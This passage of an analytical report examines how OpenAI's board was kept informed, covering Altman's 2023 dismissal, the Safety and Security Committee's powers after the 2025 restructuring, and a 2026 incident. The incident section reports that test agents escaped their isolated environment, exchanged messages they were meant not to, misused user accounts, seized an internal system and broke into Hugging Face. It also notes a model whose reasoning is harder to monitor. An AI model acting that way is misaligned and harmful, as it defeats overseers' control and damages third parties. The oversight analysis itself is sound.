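Toner also complained about the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies using money from Microsoft and other outsiders. Altman legally owned the fund. Toner said he did not tell the board this while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. Marcus, in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*, compares this ownership with Altman's statement to the US Senate that he held no equity in OpenAI. OpenAI replied that putting the fund in Altman's name was the quickest way to set it up, that the arrangement was temporary and that he had no financial interest in practice. This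 reply explains why Altman owned the fund, but not why directors responsible for policing conflicts of interest were unaware that he did. Altman later gave up ownership of the fund. In court, he confirmed a further, indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, the start-up programme he used to run, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

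The most serious complaint, for a board meant to put safety first, concerns safety reviews. Toner said in a podcast interview, transcribed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so directors could not tell how well they worked. She gave few details, but two disputes about versions of GPT-4 came up at the trial. Both involve the Deployment Safety Board, an internal body that reviewed models before release.

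Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who had worked on preparing for advanced AI, testified that Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the safety board evaluated it. She did not think the model was very dangerous, but she wanted the company to build reliable habits before its models became more powerful. The news report *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists the release among the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal. Campbell's account doesn't show that Altman knew about the release beforehand or hid it afterwards.

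The dispute about GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, involves Altman directly. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that he told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. When asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*. Sutskever had described the episode in a memo to the independent directors. But when OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, he conceded that he had heard about it only from Murati and had never asked Jason Kwon, the executive whose legal opinion was at issue. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, or whether Altman had supported or opposed a review.

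Schizer said a board could not accept a chief executive releasing the model without review and falsely saying none was needed, even if the model proved safe. He was assuming Musk's lawyers could prove those facts, so his opinion is not evidence that the events happened. Murati's testimony is much stronger evidence because she was describing her own conversation, but the false statement she described was made to her and not to the board.

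The directors' best example of a false statement to the board concerns Toner's seat. In October 2023 she co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. In the interview reported by Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, she said that Altman then lied to other directors to get her removed. McCauley testified that Altman misrepresented her position by telling another director that she wanted Toner gone. McCauley knew what she wanted, so she was well placed to say that this was false. This kind of falsehood is also the easiest for a board to catch, because the directors only had to speak to each other, whereas they had no comparable way to check a statement about a safety review.

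### How the complaints reached the directors

In October 2023 two executives told the board that they could not trust Altman and did not believe he would change. They brought screenshots, Toner said in an interview quoted by Gizmodo. One of the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever for supporting material, and Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo. It began with the accusation that Altman showed a consistent pattern of lying and set his executives against one another. Sutskever sent it only to the independent directors, in a disappearing email. He testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear".

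The directors at last had an independent source of information, but nearly everything in it came from Murati. Sutskever repeated her account of why Altman had left Y Combinator without checking it with Brad Lightcap, the executive who had told her. The memo suggested that directors talk to certain employees, but Sutskever did not know whether they did. He said it hadn't occurred to him to approach the people he named. He now thinks that second-hand knowledge is a reason to investigate further.

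Sutskever spoke up only after directors he considered friendly to Altman had left. According to the theory of friendly boards, a chief executive tells a strict board less. If other senior staff think as Sutskever did, a friendly board may hear more from the chief executive but less from everyone else.

### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that the board had fired him. In its announcement, the board said it had done so because Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", as quoted in Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, but it gave no examples. Sutskever then explained the decision to staff in terms of OpenAI's mission, which encouraged speculation that the board had seen something frightening in the technology. Toner later denied that it had.

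After complaining for a year that they weren't being told enough, the directors shared almost no information with anyone. Murati, who became interim chief executive, had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, but she testified that she wanted him to stay in the job and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that his company also asked the board for clarity while preparing to hire Altman and other OpenAI staff if necessary.

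Altman and Brockman were less reticent. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of the two men calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Microsoft soon announced that it had hired them both to lead a new AI group. About 700 employees signed a letter demanding Altman's return and threatening to resign. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever signed too. Hendrix (2023) recalls in *The Saga at OpenAI* that at one point nearly all of OpenAI's staff seemed ready to leave for Microsoft.

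Many of the employees who supported Altman also stood to lose money. OpenAI was arranging a tender offer, in which an outside buyer would purchase employees' shares, and the company's collapse would have ended it. McCauley testified that the dismissal coincided with this sale. Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Altman instead attributed the support to a group of people who shared a mission. Sutskever said that he had not been worried about losing his own shares. Both motives may have played a part, and nobody can now measure them separately. But the employees who had a financial reason to want Altman back had heard no detailed case against him.

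Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, which was a serious misjudgement. The directors outside the company were no better placed to predict the reaction. Sutskever saw McCauley at the office about as often as the board met, and Toner, who lived in Washington at least part of the time, did not attend every meeting in person.

In a meeting with the board, the executive team said that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever remembers it, Toner replied that it would be consistent. A nonprofit director can defend that position, because the mission is to benefit humanity and the company is only a means to it. But it alarmed staff whose jobs and savings depended on OpenAI. That weekend the directors also discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. The talks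 were brief and ended because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

Toner later said that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her during the crisis (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner and McCauley resigned, D'Angelo stayed, and the software executive Bret Taylor became chair of a new board. Microsoft still had no vote. Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement, but a lawyer for Musk said that Microsoft was instrumental in both the reinstatement and the choice of the new board. Either way, Microsoft's offer of jobs made the employees' threat credible.

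### The review and the verdict

Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the Board" and felt bad about the "misunderstandings", according to KTVU's *Live updates*. He accepted that trust had broken down and described a big difference of opinion. According to The New Yorker, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #16*, people on a call after the dismissal recalled the directors pressing Altman to admit a pattern of deception, and Altman answering, "I can't change my personality." Altman does not remember saying it.

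In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. They believed the dismissal would ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company.

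The summary attributes the dismissal to a loss of trust and rules out concerns about product safety, the pace of development, finances, or statements to investors and customers. Taylor repeated this in remarks quoted in OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), calling it "simply a breakdown in trust". He also said the old board had acted in good faith. Trust is harder to separate from safety than the summary implies, because directors may lose trust in a chief executive partly over what he tells them about safety reviews. They could then truthfully say that no dangerous product prompted the dismissal, even though they had a safety problem.

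WilmerHale also concluded that the announcement of 17 November accurately recounted the board's reasons, which confirms that the directors thought Altman had not been candid. The summary contains no finding on whether they were right, and OpenAI did not publish the full report. According to The Decoder, Toner and McCauley complained that the company had not shared it even internally.

The trial put the former directors' complaints on the record under oath, but it did not resolve them. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims, and Musk said he would appeal. His claims were for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, so the jurors would not have had to rule on Altman's candour with the board even if the suit had been on time. Zico Kolter, a director since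 August 2024, testified that he had not seen the company put profit before safety, but this does little to settle the complaints because he was not on the board in 2023.

### Why the board was uninformed

There is more direct evidence for withholding than for any other explanation. Toner and McCauley both testified that Altman misled the board, and Murati described a false statement about a safety review. These witnesses have interests of their own, since Toner and McCauley lost their seats and Murati and Sutskever now run rival companies. But Sutskever estimated his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, so he had a strong financial reason not to damage the company. The testimony makes it likely that Altman withheld or distorted some things the board needed to know. It doesn't show that he meant to hide every item on the directors' list, and the ChatGPT item has a good innocent explanation.

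The lack of a reporting system better explains why the board was not told about ChatGPT. A rule requiring executives to notify the board before each release would have covered ChatGPT, however minor they thought it was. It would also have made concealment harder, because an executive would have had to break the rule or file a false report. GPT-4 Turbo is the strongest example. Sutskever was both chief scientist and a director, yet two years later he did not know whether the model had gone through a safety review. Executives could have informed him and every other director with one line in a regular report.

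The directors share the blame for this. They controlled the nonprofit, and after ChatGPT's release they knew that the company could launch products without telling them. Toner said they took so long to act because Altman always had an innocuous-sounding explanation. But a board that doubts an explanation can ask for documents, or require someone other than the chief executive to report to it. Sutskever thought the board rushed the dismissal because it was inexperienced. Inexperience may also explain why it did not set up better reporting, although any part-time board would find that difficult with an executive who resists oversight.

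There is less evidence that directors overlooked information they already had. The complaints are mostly about facts that never reached them, and none of the examples involves a warning they missed in the board papers. The directors' limited presence at the company better explains why they misread the staff than why they didn't know about ChatGPT.

McCauley's testimony connects insulation with the other explanations. She said she had been cautiously optimistic about a structure built to resist pressure from investors, but that it relied on the organisation's leaders to keep the board informed. She told the court the directors weren't confident that what they heard "allowed us to make decisions in an informed way". Insulation left the independent directors with nobody whose own money depended on checking what Altman said, though it didn't cause him to withhold anything.

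### What an investor's director would have known

OpenAI's board had no investor director. Microsoft would have been the natural choice to provide one, since it supplied OpenAI with computing power as well as money. The table gives a rough judgement of how much a director from Microsoft could have told the board.

| Matter | Chance that Microsoft's director would have known | Reason to raise it with the board |
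|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT launch | Fair, through staff who worked with OpenAI | Strong, since it affected computing costs and products |
| Ownership of the Startup Fund | Good, because Microsoft had money in the fund | Some, since it was a possible conflict of interest |
| Accuracy of Altman's accounts of safety processes | Low, except where Microsoft took part in them | Some, mainly if a failure could hurt the business |
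| GPT-4 release in India | High, because Microsoft carried it out | Weak, since it would expose Microsoft's own lapse |
| What Altman told Murati about GPT-4 Turbo | Low, because it was a private conversation | Some |
| Executives' distrust of Altman | Low, because they feared he would find out | Mixed, since Microsoft valued him highly |

The release in India comes closest to being something an investor knew and the directors did not, so it is the best evidence that insulation deprived the board of information. It also shows the limits of relying on an investor for safety information, because the investor had itself gone ahead without the review.

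When ChatGPT launched, the board included Hoffman, a venture capitalist whose charitable foundation had invested in OpenAI's for-profit company. Yet the directors who have testified say the board had no warning of the launch. This only partly tests whether a director with an investor's outlook keeps a board informed, because Hoffman did not represent Microsoft, which had staff and access to the technology.

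Directors with outside loyalties can also pass information out of the company. OpenAI's lawyers portrayed Zilis as an ally who had helped Musk from inside. When asked whether passing him information was part of her job as a director, she replied, "Certainly not", according to California Insider. A director from Microsoft would have raised a similar worry, since Microsoft sold its own AI products.

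A reporting channel for staff could have given OpenAI's board more of the facts it was missing, including those Microsoft could not see. OpenAI created an anonymous whistleblower hotline only in March 2024, when it also set up new board committees. Before that, directors seem to have depended on individuals who chose to come forward. One outside tester of GPT-4 found that a supposedly safer version was almost the same as the original, which would help with anything from a medical diagnosis to planning a terrorist attack. He took his concerns to a director and urged the board to try the model for itself. Sutskever waited at least a year before acting on his own concerns.

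OpenAI's exit agreements gave former employees a further reason to stay silent, because they could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said in 2024 that he had not known about these terms and was embarrassed by them, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. OpenAI then began to remove the terms. Such agreements can discourage people from speaking to the press after they leave, which removes another way for a part-time director to learn about the company.

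### Can an AI company govern itself?

Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that if any AI company could have governed itself safely, it would have been OpenAI, but that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They wanted governments to regulate AI companies. McCauley also said at the trial that it is far from ideal for decisions affecting the public to depend on one chief executive.

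The directors' experience supports part of this argument. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but people without board votes forced it to reverse course. Employees with shares to sell could threaten to leave, and a large investor could promise to hire them. The board's insulation from investors affected only who could appoint or remove directors, so it did not protect them from pressure by either group.

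It is harder to show that any such board would have failed. The directors acted hastily, had checked little of Sutskever's evidence, and gave staff and Microsoft almost nothing they could use to defend the decision. A board that had gathered documents over several months, spoken to more employees and explained its decision on the first day might have kept enough of the staff to hold out. It might also have lost, because the share sale would still have been pending and Microsoft would still have been hiring. The case for regulation holds either way, because even a competent board can only act on what it knows, and a regulator with the power to demand safety records would not have to wait for a chief executive to volunteer them.

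Toner told The Verge's podcast *Decoder* in November 2026 that she would "of course" vote for the dismissal again, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). Asked whether Altman was trustworthy, she said her position was clear, but that the world was in trouble if it depended on one person being trustworthy. She favours structures that involve more people with more perspectives. Altman told the jury that he and his co-founders had started OpenAI partly because they thought no one person should control artificial general intelligence, however good that person's intentions.

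## OpenAI since 2024: written rights to information for a safety committee

The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had the power to fire him but received no regular reports on what the company was about to release. OpenAI has since given its nonprofit board a Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which reviews safety and can delay or halt a model's release. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware turned some of the committee's powers and rights to information into commitments they can enforce. The committee has used its powers at least twice, but it is much less certain that it learns of problems executives would rather not disclose.

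### From advice to a veto

At first, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024, two months after Altman rejoined the board. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, led it, and the other members were Altman, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had commanded US Cyber Command, joined in June. Because Altman was a member, staff who doubted what he was telling the board would have had to say so in front of him or go around the committee.

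In July 2024, Microsoft gave up the non-voting observer's seat it had received on OpenAI's board after the 2023 crisis, while competition authorities were looking into the relationship between the two companies. The seat had let Microsoft attend board meetings and see confidential papers. It probably informed Microsoft more than it informed the directors, since an observer mostly listens.

In September 2024 the committee got more authority, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, replaced Taylor as chair. Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* reported that Altman had left the committee. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) says the members would receive briefings from company leaders on the safety evaluations of major releases, get regular reports on technical assessments and on monitoring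 after release, and have regular contact with the safety and security teams. Together with the full board, they could delay a release until the company had dealt with their concerns.

The 2024 arrangement provides the kind of operational reporting the 2023 board lacked. Under it, leaders should brief the committee on a model like GPT-4 Turbo before its release, provided they consider the release major.

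### The bargain behind the restructuring

Commercial pressure led to the next change. Investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in late 2024, but the money would become debt unless OpenAI became a more traditional business with no cap on profits, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*. OpenAI's first restructuring plan, published that December, would have left the nonprofit to do charity work, with no more say over the business than any minority shareholder. The two attorneys general, who supervise charities, pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and in 2025 it agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

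The new structure took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation (PBC) that runs the business. Only the Foundation can appoint the PBC's directors, but shareholders can remove them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition of campaigners that includes a former OpenAI employee, explains that removal takes a two-thirds vote and that shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation started with 26 percent of the shares. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, the other shareholders need about 90 percent of their own votes to reach two thirds of the total. The PBC's board is therefore still insulated, though investors have more power over it than they had over the board of 2023.

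Until 2025, the nonprofit managed the whole business, and the mission came before profit in every decision. Now the mission has to come first only in decisions about safety and security. Like the Danish foundations, the OpenAI Foundation also now gains financially when its company does. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the deal, and it will receive more shares if the share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The coalition worries that this financial interest could bias the committee towards speed.

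### What the memorandum grants

The California Attorney General (2025) recorded OpenAI's commitments in a signed memorandum of understanding. Seven of its clauses concern what the nonprofit can learn and do.

Clause 8 requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security issues. This is stricter than a PBC director's ordinary duty to balance the two, and it gives a director who votes to delay a launch a good legal answer to an angry investor. But its effect depends heavily on which decisions count as safety decisions. Stopping a dangerous model obviously counts, but the board might treat the budget for monitoring, or a promise to deliver a model to a customer by June, as ordinary business. OpenAI has not published its interpretation of the clause.

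Clause 9 keeps the Safety and Security Committee in the nonprofit and requires a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over what the public benefit corporation does about safety and security. This right must match the committee's practice before the restructuring, which was based on a resolution the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024. OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the resolution, although the attorney general was to receive the contract, so outsiders can't tell whether executives must report incidents to the committee.

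Under clause 11 the committee can require measures to reduce a risk, including halting a release, even if the model passes the company's risk thresholds, so executives can't settle the matter by pointing to a test score. The power also gives the committee a routine response much less drastic than dismissing the chief executive. It is less clear whether the committee could stop a training run or an internal test. Its oversight under clause 9 extends to development, but a release is the only thing clause 11 expressly lets it halt. Staff may not know about the power. Not For Private Gain (2026) found that the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's written procedure for deciding when a model is safe to release, dated from April 2025 and did not mention the power.

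Under Clause 10, the committee's chair, Kolter, must sit on the nonprofit's board and may not sit on the PBC's, so he owes no duty to the PBC's shareholders. He may attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees, and he receives everything that the board regularly receives, along with any additional information it gets about safety and security. Unlike Microsoft's observer, who could listen but had no power to act on the information, Kolter can report what he hears to a committee that can stop a release.

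Clause 13 requires the PBC to provide, without charge, the employees, research, models and other support that the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. This is a strong right on paper, but most members of that board are also directors of the PBC, which would have to provide the support.

Clause 14 gave OpenAI a year to have at least one director besides the chair who serves only on the nonprofit's board. Clause 21 requires everyone who sits on both boards to take annual training on their duties to each. The PBC's chief compliance officer provides the training with outside lawyers, so an employee of the company helps train the people who oversee it. The training may help directors remember which role they are in, but they won't learn anything about the company's models from it.

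Delaware obtained almost the same terms as California. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the mission-only rule, the committee's powers, the chair's observation rights and the second separate director in nearly identical words. Not For Private Gain also matches the training and the annual public report to clauses in Delaware's full statement. The main difference in the terms is that only California made OpenAI promise to keep its headquarters in the state. California also has a signed agreement and can take disputes to a San Francisco court, while Delaware issued a statement that it would not object to the restructuring on these conditions. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. A second enforcer is useful, but Delaware's terms don't give the chair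 any additional information.

### If executives never tell the board

Every right in clause 10 depends on what the PBC's board is doing or receiving. To take an invented example, engineers discover in March that a monitoring system was off for a month while a new model was training. They tell their managers, who switch it back on. The model is not due for release until autumn, and nobody mentions the lapse to the PBC's board.

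| Route | What reaches the chair |
|---|---|
| Meetings of the PBC's board and committees (clause 10) | Nothing, because nobody raises the lapse |
| Papers the PBC's board regularly receives (clause 10) | Nothing, unless a standing report covers such lapses |
| Additional safety information given to the PBC's board (clause 10) | Nothing, because the board received none |
| Briefing before a major release (2024 practice) | Perhaps an account in the autumn, if executives include it |
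| Contact with safety teams (2024 practice) | Perhaps an early warning, if someone knows and speaks up |
| Access to employees and research (clause 13) | Possibly the full story, if the nonprofit knows to ask |

Clause 10 entitles the chair to the same information as the PBC's directors, but not to everything its executives see. If the clause had existed in 2023, it would have guaranteed the chair only the information that directors Toner and McCauley received, which was not enough for them to oversee the company.

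Altman's seat on the PBC's board doesn't solve the problem, because even if he knows about the lapse, on any natural reading nobody has shared it with the board. Having executives on the board did not keep the other directors informed about ChatGPT. It is less clear whether an executive who tells Taylor, the chair of both boards, in a private call has shared the lapse with the board. If not, the clause gives Kolter no right to hear about it.

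A smaller gap is that the chair is entitled to one-off information only if it relates to safety and security, so somebody has to decide whether it does. A paper about a contract that commits OpenAI to a delivery date might look purely commercial, even if that date is why people are rushing the tests. The chair would still hear about the contract if the board discussed it at a meeting he attended.

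A duty to report incidents directly to the committee, whether or not the PBC's board hears of them, would close most of the gap in the committee's rights to information. The unpublished contract under clause 9 may already include such a duty.

### Delays, and a model that OpenAI shelved

In an interview for *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter said that the 2025 agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had. He would not say whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. "In many other times", he added, it had asked for information or more data before its final review, which ended up delaying the model. He said that nobody had pushed back.

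The delays caused by requests for data are more relevant to the information gap. In the earlier worked example, an executive kept quiet because she could lose the launch by telling the board. If the committee won't finish its review until it has the data, keeping quiet also delays her, so she has a reason to answer quickly and fully, at least on subjects the committee knows to ask about.

Kolter did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Executives may not have pushed back because they respect the committee, or because its requests were too modest to bother them. He was describing his own work at a trial in which OpenAI was a defendant. Still, two formal delays and a number of informal ones are better evidence of real oversight than anything on record from the 2023 board before it dismissed Altman.

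The committee has this leverage only when there is a launch to delay. The agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in OpenAI's internal tests, and no public information shows whether anyone had told the committee about earlier warning signs.

The committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. It very probably reviewed GPT-6 Astra, which came out on 3 September 2026 and was the first model that OpenAI rated as having a critical level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor. The members therefore had a lot to ask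 about, but the overview does not mention the committee, so the public can't tell what they asked or whether they set conditions.

Later that month OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for how it told users about its work. Jain's reported explanation does not mention the committee, and there is no public evidence that the committee took part. It may have pressed for the decision in private, or executives may have stopped the model before it reached a final review, perhaps because they expected the committee to refuse it. The latter would be a benefit of the committee's veto, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it happened, and it would be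 wrong to count the decision as a third formal delay.

### Two directors out of eleven

At the start of September 2026 the Foundation had ten directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, had joined in July.

On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. He is not a director of OpenAI's public benefit corporation, so his appointment met the requirement in clause 14 of the memorandum about seven weeks before the deadline. Two of the eleven directors now serve only on the Foundation's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page that grades the company's compliance, accepts that the appointment satisfied the memorandum but says OpenAI did the minimum at the last minute.

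Christiano led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on getting AI to act as people intend (alignment), and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at roughly 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He does not think OpenAI or the industry as a whole is on track to make the risk acceptable. He wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that outsiders should judge all developers by behaviour they can verify.

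Christiano seems unlikely to be a friendly director. His expertise may matter more than his independence, because a right to request information is most useful to someone who knows what to request. He will also attend the PBC's board meetings as a non-voting observer. But the memorandum guarantees observation rights only to the committee's chair, so his observer seat depends on OpenAI's continued agreement.

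Not For Private Gain objects that the same people are supposed to control the company for the nonprofit and run it as directors of the PBC. The nonprofit's power to remove the PBC's directors means little if the directors would have to remove themselves. The coalition argues that if most of them were loyal mainly to the PBC, the nonprofit would control the company in name only. Clause 8 eases the conflict over safety because directors must put the mission first in both roles, but it doesn't help when they are deciding whether something is a safety question.

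On the other hand, overlap is an easy way to keep a nonprofit board informed. Nine of the OpenAI nonprofit's directors also sit on the PBC's board, so they hear whatever it hears without needing a special right. Replacing them all with outsiders would make the nonprofit more independent, but the new directors would know less about the company unless they had rights like Kolter's. Giving a few separate directors full access to the PBC's meetings is a sensible compromise. Two may be too few, since they can't outvote the rest of the nonprofit's board, and as of late 2025 the safety committee's three members besides Kolter were all also PBC directors.

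### Part-time members without visible staff

All the committee's members are part-time. In 2025 Not For Private Gain called it unrealistic to expect part-time directors alone to oversee a company with thousands of employees and a fast-changing technology, and asked for full-time staff and expert consultants. By September 2026 Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the PBC. The nonprofit's announced hires worked on grants and general operations, and it had no chief executive. In March 2026 WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* reported that the nonprofit was recruiting an executive director to oversee its grantmaking.

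At the Musk trial, Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the PBC, was asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that does AI research and "ensures safety". That was a reasonable answer about research staff, but he left out the nonprofit's most important job, which is to oversee safety at the PBC.

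The coalition's evidence is mostly a lack of announcements, and OpenAI could have lent the committee employees under clause 13 without telling anyone. Those employees would help with the reading, but they would not give the committee a fully independent channel of information, because their careers would still depend on the company's executives. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was cautiously optimistic about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Ten months later he signed the coalition's criticisms.

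Not For Private Gain also counts six of the ten directors who served before Christiano as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market:

| Director | Tie |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, including the fusion company Helion Energy |
| Bret Taylor | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer |
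| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| David Vélez | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Runs BNY, an OpenAI customer |

Under the memorandum, most of the PBC's directors must be independent, but the PBC's board decides whether a tie could compromise a director's judgement. The OECD lists a stricter test, under which a significant business link is enough to disqualify someone. If a director runs a bank that buys OpenAI's models, the bank would suffer if the models failed, and he may learn from his staff how they behave in use, which other directors don't know. But he may also want early access to new models and good relations with OpenAI. A stake in a company that sells to OpenAI is a clearer problem, since its value rises with OpenAI's spending. *OpenAI Report Card* says that D'Angelo, an SSC member since the start,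 and Altman own shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum.

OpenAI's defence rests partly on Christiano. Taylor said his experience and technical judgement would strengthen the committee, and the Foundation said its governance is stronger with people who are prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions. Christiano found that the other committee members, the board and the company's leaders were taking the risks seriously. OpenAI has also widened access for outsiders. In November 2026 it announced agreements to give four independent evaluators (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) what it calls "deep access" to models, training data, monitoring systems and staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Evaluators with that access could do much of the investigating that part-time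 directors can't. They would help the committee most if they could report findings directly to it, without waiting for a public report.

### A missing report and a lawsuit

Clause 17 requires the PBC to publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. Not For Private Gain expected the first report around the end of October 2026 and asked that it explain how the committee learns of incidents, what resources the committee has and when it has used its powers. No report seems to have appeared by early December.

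Clause 18 was also supposed to give the attorney general his own information about OpenAI. Under it, senior people from the PBC meet his office every quarter, members of a committee of the nonprofit's board meet it twice a year, and OpenAI must supply timely information about its operations. On 16 November 2026 the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over how it tests its models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The defendants include both the Foundation and the PBC. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the safety incidents it knows about and answered subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages.

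No court has ruled on these allegations. On its lawyers' advice, a company might also withhold information from a state that is investigating it while telling its own directors everything. But if Bonta's account is right, he did not get a full list of incidents despite a signed promise of timely information, so the committee has good reason to check whether its own list is complete.

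## OpenAI's 2026 security incident: how far up the warnings went

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI staff had noticed signs of trouble as early as May. The independent directors of 2023 complained that the chief executive kept things from them. In 2026, some of the most important facts seem not to have reached senior managers either, so a board that relied on those managers for information couldn't have learned those facts from them.

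A warning can fail because nobody recognises the signal, because an employee recognises it but nobody senior hears of it, or because a senior person hears it and carries on anyway. Better monitoring would help in the first case, and a rule about what to report would help in the second. Neither would do much in the third, which is when it matters most whether the board hears the warning too.

### Who knew what, and when

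Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026. The table shows messages that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) left for one another in a shared internal system. OpenAI meant these agents to work separately.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Agents misused the accounts of Hugging Face users | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
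| Late May | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff, who advised that stopping the test "was not required" |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system | Responders and the leaders in charge of them, though the leaders did not grasp that agents were exchanging messages |
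| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests after repairs | The same people, presumably |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, but not OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | The public, though nobody yet knew OpenAI's part in it |
| 19–20 July | A new alarm led OpenAI to connect its own agents with the breach | Responders, then executives |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its involvement | The public |
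| 26 August | OpenAI published its report, including the warnings of May and June | The public |

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. OpenAI realised three days later that the intruder was its own AI agent. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a late-July Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, described a delay of about a week. OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" in the report but did not identify them when asked, and its own timeline later confirmed the delay.

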